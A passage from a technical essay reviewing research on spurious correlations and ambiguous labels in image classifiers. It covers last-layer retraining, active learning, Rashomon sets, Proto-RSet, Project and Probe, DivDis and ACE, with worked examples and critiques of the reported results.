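Even with balanced pictures, many different heads could fit the labels. The new head for Waterbirds had about 500 pictures to learn from and 2,048 coordinates to weigh, so by Cover's theorem a head could have fitted any labels on those pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so favours heads that use few coordinates. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

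### What the embedding has to contain

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared embeddings from differently trained networks by retraining the last layer of each. One training method, group DRO, uses information about the groups to minimise the error on the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds it reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8% for ordinary training. With new heads fitted to balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of group DRO's advantage had come from better weights in the last layer, so the embeddings from ordinary training could support much the same heads.

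The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group after retraining rose roughly linearly with a network's ordinary accuracy. With ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained network, they reached 97% on Waterbirds. On satellite images labelled with 62 types of land use or building, where performance varies by region of the world, their best accuracy for the worst region was 50%, a record at the time.

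Retraining the linear head sometimes cannot recover the intended concept. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training small networks, without pretraining, on "dominoes", images with an easy handwritten digit (0 or 1) above something harder. When the upper digit predicted the class of the lower half in every training image, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new head could still recover the lower half if it showed another digit or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, a new head did about as well as one on a network trained only on the upper digits, which reached just 61.4%. When as few as 1% of the training images broke this pattern, a new head recovered cars and trucks with high accuracy.

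The intended concept was therefore lost when the correlation was complete and the misleading feature was also much easier to learn. Freezing a pretrained model avoids this danger, because training on a misleading labelled set can't change the frozen features. But the embedding must then already contain the concept.

A concept can also be present in the features but weak. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture where people would use shape. When shown pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. This raised the figure to 34.0%, so a new head could make more use of shape, but no head they fitted made it dominant. A network with all its layers trained on those images reached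 81.4%.

### Where the missing information comes from

The balanced pictures in these experiments let researchers test whether an embedding contains information about the bird, but they also supply the information that the bird is what matters. Some later studies found that a new head improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out pictures were as unbalanced as the original training set. From these results, it seemed that retraining might uncover a neglected candidate without being given that information.

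Hill and colleagues concluded that it does not. They varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set independently, keeping the total amount of data fixed. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the size of the majority groups to equal size. Retraining the head clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the balance was worse. On Waterbirds, a new head fitted to data with a given balance had a worst-group accuracy close to that of an entire network trained with the same balance.

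They also explain why earlier results had looked better. In Waterbirds the standard validation set is more balanced than the training set, so retraining on it adds balance without any deliberate balancing. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives extra weight to the held-out pictures that the first classifier does badly on. In Waterbirds many of those show birds on the wrong background, so the method improves the balance without background labels.

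That is an advance when the data contain exceptions, because it can find them automatically. When the correlation is complete, the bird matches the background in every picture. The first classifier may still be less confident about some pictures than others, but reweighting them can't create a picture in which the bird and background don't match.

Last-layer retraining is therefore strong evidence that an embedding contains a candidate concept, but weak evidence that a program would propose it. Someone who assembles a balanced set has already identified both the intended concept and its rival. A program given only the matched pictures has no way to tell the head that detects birds from all the other heads that fit them. The bird head's high accuracy on new test pictures does show that it is a good concept to have in the inventory. Fitting it to 20 matched pictures would not have shown that,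 since many other heads would fit them too.

### Requesting labels for uncertain pictures

Active learning can also supply the missing information. The program doesn't need to name its candidates if it can pick out pictures they classify differently. The two-coordinate example suggests that choosing the least certain pictures will do this when the current head gives the rival features similar weight. The least certain pictures are those with scores nearest zero. For the head (1, 1), they are the dark tank and the bright forest, which separate "tank" from "bright". After the brightness coordinate has been multiplied by five, the dark tank scores −0.92, and the program chooses pictures of middling brightness instead, which is the failure Arbital warned about.

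Tamkin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with pretrained image and text models. They started with 40 labelled pictures from Waterbirds and let the program request labels for 320 more, five at a time. After each round they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all the labels so far. They compared this program with one that requested labels for random pictures.

| Dataset | Task | Saving in labels | Gain in accuracy |
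|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | 5 times fewer | 11 points |
| iWildCam | animal species in camera-trap photographs | 1.8 times fewer | 9 points |
| Treeperson | whether a photograph contains a person | 1.6 times fewer | 2 points |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | 1.3 times fewer | 1 point |

The headline figure of five times fewer labels comes from the dataset with the most artificial correlation, and the savings elsewhere were much smaller. On Waterbirds, most of the gain came from pictures whose background didn't match the bird, where accuracy rose by 25 points on average. The program had selected these for labelling far more often than random selection would have. The gains also shrank as Tamkin and colleagues weakened the correlation between bird and background, which supports their view that the benefit came from resolving ambiguity.

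On Waterbirds, a model without pretraining gained nothing from choosing its queries. It requested extra pictures with water backgrounds, whatever the bird, while the pretrained models requested extra pictures of both land birds on water and water birds on land. This resembles the difference between a head that one feature dominates and a head that mixes two. But pretraining on a large collection was not always enough. On the camera-trap photographs, a model pretrained on the smaller version of ImageNet did no better than random choice, while models pretrained on a larger version did better. On tissue samples with tumours and on satellite images, choosing uncertain cases was no better than random choice and sometimes worse, even with a pretrained model.

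Their explanation is that pretraining makes the relevant attributes linearly separable, but the direct evidence for it is modest. They trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to sort Waterbirds pictures into the four combinations of bird and background. It scored 40% with the pretrained model and 31% without pretraining, while guessing would score 25%. Forty per cent is low if the features make both attributes linearly separable, and it is well below the 88.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained for birds alone from frozen ImageNet features. The tasks and models differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the 40% score makes it hard to credit linear separability with the whole effect. The main experiments don't isolate its contribution either, since fine-tuning changed the features in every round.

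The starting sets were probably not completely ambiguous. If the 40 Waterbirds pictures were a random draw from the training set, they would include two mismatches on average and would have only about a 13% chance of including none. In most runs, the model would therefore have had at least one mismatch to learn from before its first query.

The supply of unlabelled pictures also limits which labels a program can request. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, it can't request a label for an example that doesn't exist. Waterbirds contains mismatched pictures whose labels a program can request. But if Aligned AI's only pictures had been of tanks on bright days, no choice of queries could have produced a dark one.

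## The set of equally good heads

A program can keep every head that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, instead of training one head and asking about the pictures with the least certain predictions. The differences between those heads show what the labels do not determine.

Breiman (2001) noticed that a dataset often has many about equally good models that describe the data differently. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In one of his experiments, recounted in *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022), he trained a neural network 100 times on data with three input variables, starting from different random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

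Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal definition. Choose a class of models *F*, a loss *L*(*f*) that measures how badly a model *f* fits the labelled data, and a tolerance δ. If *L*\* is the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves, the Rashomon set is

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + δ }.

The Rashomon set depends on *F*, the loss and δ. Suppose *F* contains the linear heads, the loss is the share of labels a head gets wrong, and δ is zero. If some head in *F* gets every label right, the Rashomon set is the set of all heads in *F* that do.

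Semenova and her co-authors also define the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the whole class that belongs to the set. In the two-coordinate example with tanks and brightness, half of all directions fit, so the ratio is ½. With 20 pictures and 768 dimensions, there are about a million possible labellings, and each direction produces one of them, so the heads that fit any one labelling make up about a millionth of the class on average. By Cover's theorem, those heads still leave the labels of hundreds of other pictures completely undetermined. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much the labelled set leaves undetermined.

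Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found a similar mismatch in whole networks. They trained 100 networks at a time, varying one source of randomness and holding the others fixed. Changing the starting weights often gave smaller Rashomon sets whose members disagreed more on individual inputs, while changing the order of the training data generally gave larger sets whose members agreed more.

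*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios, given the way practitioners usually train models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where labels are not noisy. She counts computer vision among these cases, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rival models can also come from a shortage of labels, as they do here. Every label in the tank pictures is correct, but "tank" and "bright" fit them equally well.

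### How much the members disagree

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual inputs among the models in a Rashomon set. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of it, both relative to a baseline model. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one member of the set differs from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single member differs from it. For example, if one of two rival heads differs from the baseline on two of ten pictures and the other differs on three others, ambiguity is 50% and discrepancy is 30%.

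The two measures can rank datasets differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a dataset about arrests had the worst discrepancy and one about apnoea had the worst ambiguity. Both measures also varied considerably depending on whether models counted as "equally good" by their loss, by how well they ranked cases, or by how well their probabilities matched observed frequencies.

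Ambiguity in this sense is the rate at which models disagree, which doesn't show whether there is concept ambiguity. With 20 labels and 768 dimensions, the heads that fit can disagree about every unlabelled picture, so the rate can be 100% even when the meaning of the labels is obvious to a person. The rate can also be low when the concept ambiguity is serious. In a collection where birds match their backgrounds 95% of the time, a set containing only the candidates "waterbird" and "water background" has a rate of 5%, though they mean different things.

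Counting yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate disagreement. If one head gives a picture a 49% probability of "yes" and another gives it 51%, they count as disagreeing completely. Hsu and Calmon's measure, Rashomon Capacity, uses the probabilities instead. For a single input with *c* possible classes, it runs from 1, when all heads give the same probabilities, to *c*, when each class has at least one head that is certain of it. If the heads' probabilities of "yes" range from 49% to 51%, the capacity is about 1.0002. If they range from 5% to 95%, it is about 1.64.

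Hsu and Calmon also prove that at most *c* members are enough to capture the whole spread for one input. For a yes-or-no concept, two heads can therefore show how much the set's predictions vary for a given picture. Another picture may need a different pair, so this doesn't reduce the set to two candidate concepts.

### The ellipsoid

The Rashomon set of an entire network is too complicated to compute, because the loss depends on a huge number of weights in an irregular way. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by freezing everything except the last layer. The networks in the paper classify a picture by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are patches from training pictures, and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. Once the image network and the prototypes are fixed, only the weights in that sum can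 vary, and fitting them is logistic regression. The same reasoning applies to a linear head on frozen CLIP features, with the embedding's coordinates in place of the similarities.

Freezing helps because the loss of a logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a program can find its lowest point reliably. Let *w*\* be the weights at that point, ℓ\* the loss there, and θ the highest loss allowed, so that the tolerance is θ − ℓ\*. Near *w*\*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

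ℓ(*w*) ≈ ℓ\* + *g*ᵀ(*w* − *w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*).

Here *g* is the slope of the loss at *w*\*, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The requirement ℓ(*w*) ≤ θ then becomes

(*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ\*),

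which describes an ellipsoid centred on *w*\*. It is long in directions where the weights can change a lot without much harm to the fit, and short where a small change does damage.

Suppose a head has two weights, *H* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.5. If *u* and *v* are the changes in the two weights, the condition is 4*u*² + *v*² ≤ 1. The allowed changes fill an ellipse with half-axes of 0.5 along *u* and 1 along *v*, so the labels constrain the first weight twice as tightly as the second.

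The ellipsoid also makes it easy to test whether a model can do without a feature. The heads that give a feature zero weight form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of weights. If this slice meets the ellipsoid, some head in the set doesn't use the feature. If *w*\* = (0.8, 0.6) in the example, dropping the second feature means *v* = −0.6. This leaves 4*u*² ≤ 0.64, so the first weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. Dropping the first feature means *u* = −0.8, which makes 4*u*² equal to 2.56. This is above the limit of 1, so every head in the set uses the first feature.

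In practice the features overlap and *H* isn't diagonal, so dropping one feature changes the weights of others. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a model, the weight of another roughly doubled to compensate, even though the two prototypes were fairly different.

### Editing a model in seconds

Donnelly and colleagues tested their method, Proto-RSet, on three datasets (birds, cars and dogs) with six image networks each. Once a network was trained, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases, and finding a model without an unwanted prototype took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy held steady as they removed up to 100 random prototypes.

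Memory was the main obstacle. With 200 classes and ten prototypes per class, an ordinary last layer has 400,000 weights, and *H* has 160 billion entries. The paper cuts the number of weights to 2,000 by letting each prototype count only towards its own class, and reports that this reduces the memory needed from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes. These figures seem to be in bits, since at four bytes per entry the totals are 0.64 terabytes and 16 megabytes, but the reduction is 40,000-fold either way. A single yes-or-no head on 768 features has a matrix of under 3 megabytes, so memory is not a problem for the proposal to list candidates.

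A user study of Proto-RSet used a network trained on pictures of 100 bird species. Every training picture had a coloured square added, with a different colour for each species, and the network learned to rely on the squares. Thirty-one people recruited online looked through the network's prototypes and removed those that showed only a square. On average they removed about 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, needed 94 minutes of computing for the same removals. On average, accuracy on pictures without squares fell by 0.5 percentage points with Proto-RSet and rose by 0.8 with ProtoPDebug, whose results varied far more.

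The study is good evidence of speed, but weaker evidence that people can find the misleading features. Donnelly and colleagues had judged only 27 of the 1,509 prototypes to be clearly about the squares, and the participants removed about three times that many. The 31 participants were a selected group, because the researchers had rejected 20 other submissions for finding too few of the 27 or for removing too many prototypes from pictures without squares. The task was also easier than finding an unknown rival concept, because the participants knew from the instructions what to look for.

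In a second case, on photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found ten prototypes that duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. By Proto-RSet's calculation, removing the tenth would take the model out of the Rashomon set. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, though it still looked like a confounder. The test for dropping a feature can show that the remaining features can't reproduce the labels, but that may only mean that the inventory lacks a good version of what the person intended. Proto-RSet can add candidates by drawing new prototypes at random from the training pictures, though these come from the same frozen network.

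### With only a few labels

The ellipsoid requires the loss to have a lowest point, which it usually lacks when the labelled set is small. If a head fits every label, doubling all its weights leaves its answers the same but makes it more confident, which lowers the logistic loss. An example with a score of 1 on the correct side contributes a loss of 0.313. At a score of 2 the loss is 0.127, and at 10 it is 0.00005. The loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so there is no *w*\*. Every head that fits the labels also enters the Rashomon set once its weights are large enough, whatever the tolerance. With 20 labels and 768 dimensions, the set again includes an unmanageable number of different heads.

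The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. Donnelly and colleagues use one with a strength of 0.0001 and allow a loss of up to 1.1 times the minimum. In the user study they raised this limit to 1.2 times, because they knew the training data were confounded and so trusted the training loss less. These settings may matter little with thousands of pictures, but with 20 they determine most of the answer. Each labelled picture adds curvature to *H* in only one direction, so 20 pictures account for at most 20 of the 768 dimensions. In the rest, the ellipsoid is a ball whose radius depends only on the penalty and the loss limit.

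To see the effect in the two-coordinate example, let the penalty be a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The table compares the best head, which weights "tank" and "bright" equally, with the best head that uses only one of them.

| λ | Loss of the equal mixture | Loss of "tank" alone or "bright" alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0906 | 0.1374 | 0.0468 (52%) |
| 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0057 | 0.0024 (71%) |

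With a limit of 1.1 times the minimum loss, both pure heads are outside the set for either value of λ. A program would report that the model needs both "tank" and "bright", even though each pure head fits every label. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the pure heads are outside the set for the larger λ and inside it for the smaller one. The pictures and labels are the same throughout. The pure heads are excluded because of the penalty, which is lower when weight is spread over both features.

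The disagreement between members is less fragile than the test for dropping a feature. With λ = 0.01 and the limit of 1.1, the weights in the set still range from about (2.4, 1.0) to (1.0, 2.4), so some members classify a dark tank as a tank and others don't. This disagreement shows that the picture's classification is undecided, even though the set contains neither of the concepts a person would name.

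### Different weights, same meaning

Many members of a Rashomon set are near-copies of one another. The heads (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) have different weights but represent essentially the same interpretation of the labels. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to most existing ways of exploring the set, including Proto-RSet. It argues that varying only the last layer covers a small part of the possible models and tends to find models with similar underlying reasoning.

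The first half of that objection doesn't hold for small labelled sets. The class of linear heads on frozen features isn't too narrow, because these heads can label hundreds of pictures in every possible way. The second half is more serious, because sampling heads at random from the ellipsoid doesn't favour the few that a person would recognise.

Retraining with different random seeds is a common way to sample whole networks, but it doesn't produce different heads. The loss for a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has only one minimum, so training that runs to completion returns the same head every time. Dropout is a faster alternative. A program sets a random selection of a trained model's weights or units to zero and keeps the result if the loss stays within the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024)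 reports speed-ups of 20 to 5,000 times over methods such as retraining. It also notes that any sample from a Rashomon set can underestimate how much the full set disagrees, since the sample may miss the members that disagree most.

Dropout would work well in the two-coordinate example, but only because each concept has a coordinate to itself. Dropping each weight of the head (1, 1) with probability ½ gives (1, 0) ("tank") a quarter of the time and (0, 1) ("bright") equally often. Suppose instead that each concept is spread evenly over 384 coordinates of its own. Random dropping would then leave each concept with about half of its weight, give or take three percentage points, so nearly every sample would still mix the two concepts about equally.

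Feng and colleagues deliberately look for variety by training ten concept bottleneck models together on one frozen image network. These models first score a picture for named concepts, such as "stripes" or "water", and then predict the class from those scores alone. Each model has its own low-rank adapters, which add a trainable product *UV* to a frozen weight matrix *W*, where *U* and *V* are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. Training penalises the worst error among the ten models, which keeps all of them accurate, and also penalises similarity between the concept scores that different models give to the same picture. They call the result a Rashomon slice, a small and varied selection from the full set.

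They tested the method on five datasets and accepted models whose total loss was within 0.03 of a reference model's, or about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on both classes and concepts. To measure variety, they listed the ten most important concepts for each accepted model and counted the distinct concepts across the lists.

| Method | Animals | Everyday objects | Birds | Skin lesions | Faces |
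|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon slice | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Retraining from random weights | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 | 6 |
| Dropout | 19 | 14 | no accepted models | no accepted models | 6 |
| Ensemble with a shared concept predictor | 33 | 19 | no accepted models | no accepted models | no accepted models |

The slice had the most variety on every dataset except faces, and on the animals it used 7.6% of the memory that retraining needed. The variety counts partly reflect how many of each method's models were accepted, since fewer models means fewer lists to combine. Still, the models appear to reach the same answer in different ways. To recognise a beaver, one relied on its teeth and small size, while another relied mainly on the absence of traits such as stripes and flight.

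In one experiment, the program also used disagreement among the ten models as a warning. When they disagreed too much, it withheld its prediction and asked an expert whether a particular concept was present in the picture. It then gave more weight to the models that matched the expert's answer, and repeated this until the models agreed or it ran out of questions. With the ten models, the program answered more cases, asked fewer questions and was more accurate on the cases it answered than with samples from a single model. Feng and colleagues report this for only two classes, beavers and one type of skin lesion. The questions were also about what a picture shows, whereas resolving concept ambiguity would require asking what the label was meant to pick out.

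All ten models share one vocabulary of concepts, chosen before training. The animal vocabulary has 85 attributes that people annotated, and the skin lesion vocabulary has 139 concepts that the researchers selected from a pool written by GPT-4. Training also uses a label for every concept in every picture, which is far more information than 20 yes-or-no labels contain. The faces dataset has only six concepts, which is why three of the four methods score exactly six. If someone had sorted those faces by lighting, and lighting was not one of the six, all ten models would have to approximate it with the concepts they had, and they could agree without any of them having found it.

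## Choosing a few heads that differ in meaning

A program that asks a user about two or three candidates has to pick them from a continuous range of heads that all fit the labels, so it needs a measure of how different two heads are. The Rashomon slice compared models by their scores for named concepts, but a plain head on frozen features has no named concepts. Researchers have instead compared the heads' weight vectors or their outputs on unlabelled inputs. Two heads can differ by either measure and still mean much the same thing.

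### Weight vectors at right angles

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) looks for directions in embedding space that each predict the label and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. It starts with frozen CLIP embeddings of 1,024 numbers and a large labelled dataset. The "project" step finds the direction Π₁ whose score predicts the labels best, then the best direction Π₂ orthogonal to Π₁, then the best Π₃ orthogonal to both, and so on up to a chosen number *d*.

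The "probe" step replaces each embedding with its *d* scores and trains a small linear classifier on them, using a few labels from the deployment setting. The final head is a weighted sum of the *d* directions. Using fewer directions leaves fewer weights to fit, and with *M* new labels, the error from limited data scales roughly as √(*d*/*M*). But if *d* is too small, there may be no combination of the directions that comes close to the intended concept. In the experiments, a few directions were enough when the new pictures resembled the original ones, but more were needed when the original correlation no longer held.

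The table compares the method with an ordinary head trained on the same new labels. One task was to recognise 17 kinds of animal, and the other was to sort satellite images of Africa into 62 types of building or land use.

| New labels per class | Animals, ordinary head | Animals, Project and Probe | Satellite images, ordinary head | Satellite images, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
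| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

The gains are modest. The probe step works from a few labels, but the project step used thousands, and Chen and colleagues also used labelled pictures from the new setting to choose *d*. On Waterbirds, the first directions resembled a background detector more than a bird detector, but a few directions together covered both background and bird. Without the orthogonality requirement, the method often learned only the misleading feature.

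Orthogonality therefore does produce variety, but a direction doesn't always carry "unique information not present in others", contrary to what Chen and colleagues write. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding records the brightness of a picture's upper half and another records the brightness of its lower half. The heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. But if the two coordinates follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99, the heads give different answers on only about 4.5% of pictures, so a user would be looking at the same concept twice.

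Distinct concepts need not be orthogonal either. Suppose the coordinates record an object's height and width relative to the average. The head (1, 0) picks out tall objects, (0, 1) wide ones and (1, 1) large ones. "Tall" and "large" are only 45 degrees apart, yet they classify a quarter of objects differently if height and width are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A procedure that requires orthogonal heads and starts with "large" can add only (1, −1), roughly "narrow for its height", so it lists neither "tall" nor "wide".

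Requiring orthogonality can even exclude every other head that fits the labels. The maximum-margin head, which ordinary training tends towards, is a weighted sum of the labelled embeddings, *w*₁ = Σ *a*ᵢ *y*ᵢ φ(*x*ᵢ), in which no *a*ᵢ is negative. For any other head *w*,

*w* · *w*₁ = Σ *a*ᵢ *y*ᵢ (*w* · φ(*x*ᵢ)).

If *w* fits all the labels, every *y*ᵢ (*w* · φ(*x*ᵢ)) is positive, so their sum is positive and *w* is not orthogonal to *w*₁. In the two-coordinate tank example, *w*₁ points along (1, 1). The only direction orthogonal to it is (1, −1), which gives every labelled picture a score of zero. Neither direction matches a concept a person would name. Their sum is (2, 0), the tank detector, so a few labels for dark tanks would let the probe step find it. The directions are useful for building a head, but they are not a list of candidates.

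Whitening the embeddings makes two heads orthogonal exactly when their scores are uncorrelated on the pictures used for the whitening, so the two brightness heads would no longer count as different. The result therefore depends on the choice of those pictures.

### Answers that are statistically independent

Lee and colleagues compare heads directly by their answers on unlabelled pictures. Their method, DivDis, trains several heads on one shared image network. Each head has to fit the labels, and each pair of heads incurs a penalty equal to the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pictures:

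*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ].

Here *a* is one head's answer, *b* is the other's, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often that combination occurs. The penalty is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. An optional term keeps each head's share of "yes" answers near a chosen value, so a head can't avoid the penalty by giving every unlabelled picture the same answer.

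Lee and colleagues explain that rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every example while using the same feature. The table shows the mutual information for several pairs of rules when the four kinds of picture in the tank example are equally common.

| Pair of rules | Pictures on which they differ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Tank" and "tank" | 0% | 0.69 |
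| "Tank" and "no tank" | 100% | 0.69 |
| "Tank" and "tank and bright" | 25% | 0.22 |
| "Tank and bright" and "tank or bright" | 50% | 0.08 |
| "Tank" and "bright" | 50% | 0 |

The penalty is lowest for the pair a person would name. It also separates the last two rows, which a simple count of disagreements would not do.

On Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background match in every labelled picture, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. DivDis chose between its two heads by requesting labels for the 16 pictures on which they disagreed most. With the same selection step, the ordinary ensemble reached 36.0%, so most of the gain came from having heads that differed. The unlabelled pictures suited the method, because bird and background conflicted in about half of them.

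DivDis was less successful with more than two concepts. In one test, each input was a collage of four small images, and all four matched the label. With four heads, the best head for each part of the collage scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs of objects, where guessing would score 50%. The last figure could have reached about 69%, so DivDis had barely found the fourth concept. Adding more heads is not a simple remedy, because it can bring back a near-continuum of candidates. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a problem with two coordinates, the heads spread over the whole range of fits, including the equal mixture.

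### A minimum amount of disagreement

Conflicts between concepts may be rare in the unlabelled pictures. Suppose half of the pictures show tanks, half are bright, and the two features conflict in only 10%. The mutual information between "tank" and "bright" is then about 0.37 nats. Two heads could lower the penalty by also disagreeing about pictures that the two concepts classify alike, so the pair that matches "tank" and "bright" no longer has the lowest penalty.

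Aligned AI built a benchmark, HappyFaces, to test methods when conflicts are rare. In the labelled images, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have the word "SAD". In some unlabelled images, the word and the expression conflict. A program has to produce one classifier for the text and another for the expression. Two copies of the text classifier would average 75%, since they would be right about all of the text and half of the expressions. DivDis worked best when about half of the unlabelled images contained a conflict. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method, then unpublished, when only 10% of them did.

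The company's approach to the problem, ACE, later appeared in a paper that gives the algorithm. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask the user for a lower bound *r* on how often the concepts disagree in the unlabelled data. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of "yes" that two heads assign to a picture. The probability that the first answers yes and the second no is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and the probability of the reverse is (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. For each of these two patterns, ACE selects the *k* unlabelled pictures with the highest probability, where *k* is *r*/2 times the number of pictures. It then treats the pattern as if it were the correct pair of labels:

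loss = (1/*k*) Σ [ −log *p*₁ − log(1 − *p*₂) ] over the top *k* for (yes, no)
 + (1/*k*) Σ [ −log(1 − *p*₁) − log *p*₂ ] over the top *k* for (no, yes).

With 64 unlabelled pictures in a batch and a bound of 10%, *k* is 3. Suppose the first head gives a dark tank a 0.6 probability of "yes" and the second gives it 0.4. Its (yes, no) probability is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. If that is among the top three in the batch, training pushes the first head towards "yes" and the second towards "no" for that picture. Pictures outside the top three for both (yes, no) and (no, yes) don't affect this part of the loss, so the heads can still agree about them. ACE repeats the selection for every batch and raises the bound gradually from zero.

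Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts has the lowest possible loss if the bound for each pattern is no higher than its true rate. For DivDis, the correct pair has the lowest loss only at one disagreement rate, which is 50% when each concept applies to half of the pictures. They also analyse D-BAT, which Matteo Pagliardini and co-authors developed at about the same time as DivDis. D-BAT penalises any agreement on unlabelled inputs, so the correct pair has the lowest loss only if the concepts disagree about all of them. These proofs don't rule out other pairs with an equally low loss. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree because of unrelated features.

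Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the labels had two possible meanings: a toy grid, two sets of images that pair a digit with something else, and completely correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the share of inputs on which the two meanings conflict to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measured accuracy on both concepts. With its bound set to 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true share was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the share rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best when the share was 50% or more and poorly when it was lower. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT was weak overall, which they attribute to datasets where neither concept is much easier than the other. D-BAT trains one head before the next, and on such datasets the first head tends to learn a mixture of the two concepts.

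They also tested ordinary Waterbirds, where about 5% of the labelled pictures break the pattern. All the methods in the table used only bird labels.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
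| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The 90.7% is impressive because ACE produced a good background classifier without any background labels. With the lower bound, though, ACE did hardly better on the worst group than ordinary training did.

A user would therefore need a good estimate of how often two unknown concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't increase the loss on held-out data much. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones, but they chose the cut-off using the true rates and the test results. They also used one version of the loss for balanced datasets and another for unbalanced ones, such as CelebA, where 98% of the conflicts were of one type. The choice of version made a significant difference. A user who sets any bound above zero is also assuming that the labels are ambiguous.

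ACE also assumes that the boundaries of concepts lie in regions of embedding space with few inputs. Pushing the heads towards confident answers moves their boundaries away from the selected pictures and into such regions. Daniels and colleagues appeal to the natural abstraction hypothesis to argue that human concepts have their boundaries there too. This is plausible for digits, since few images are halfway between a 0 and a 1, but less so for brightness, because an ordinary photograph collection includes every level of it. Daniels and colleagues' version of the toy grid also suits the assumption, because it replaces Lee and colleagues' evenly spread points with four tight clusters.

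None of these DivDis and ACE results comes from frozen features. DivDis trains the image network together with its heads. For ACE, the two heads shared a ResNet-50 network for images or BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. Daniels and colleagues don't say that they trained these networks, but they gave each D-BAT head a separate one because D-BAT freezes one model while training another, which would have been pointless if the networks had been frozen throughout. A trainable network can develop new features that help its heads disagree, so these experiments don't show how well the same losses would pick out concepts from a fixed embedding. Project and Probe uses a fixed embedding, but with thousands of labels.

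### Reweighting a hundred heads

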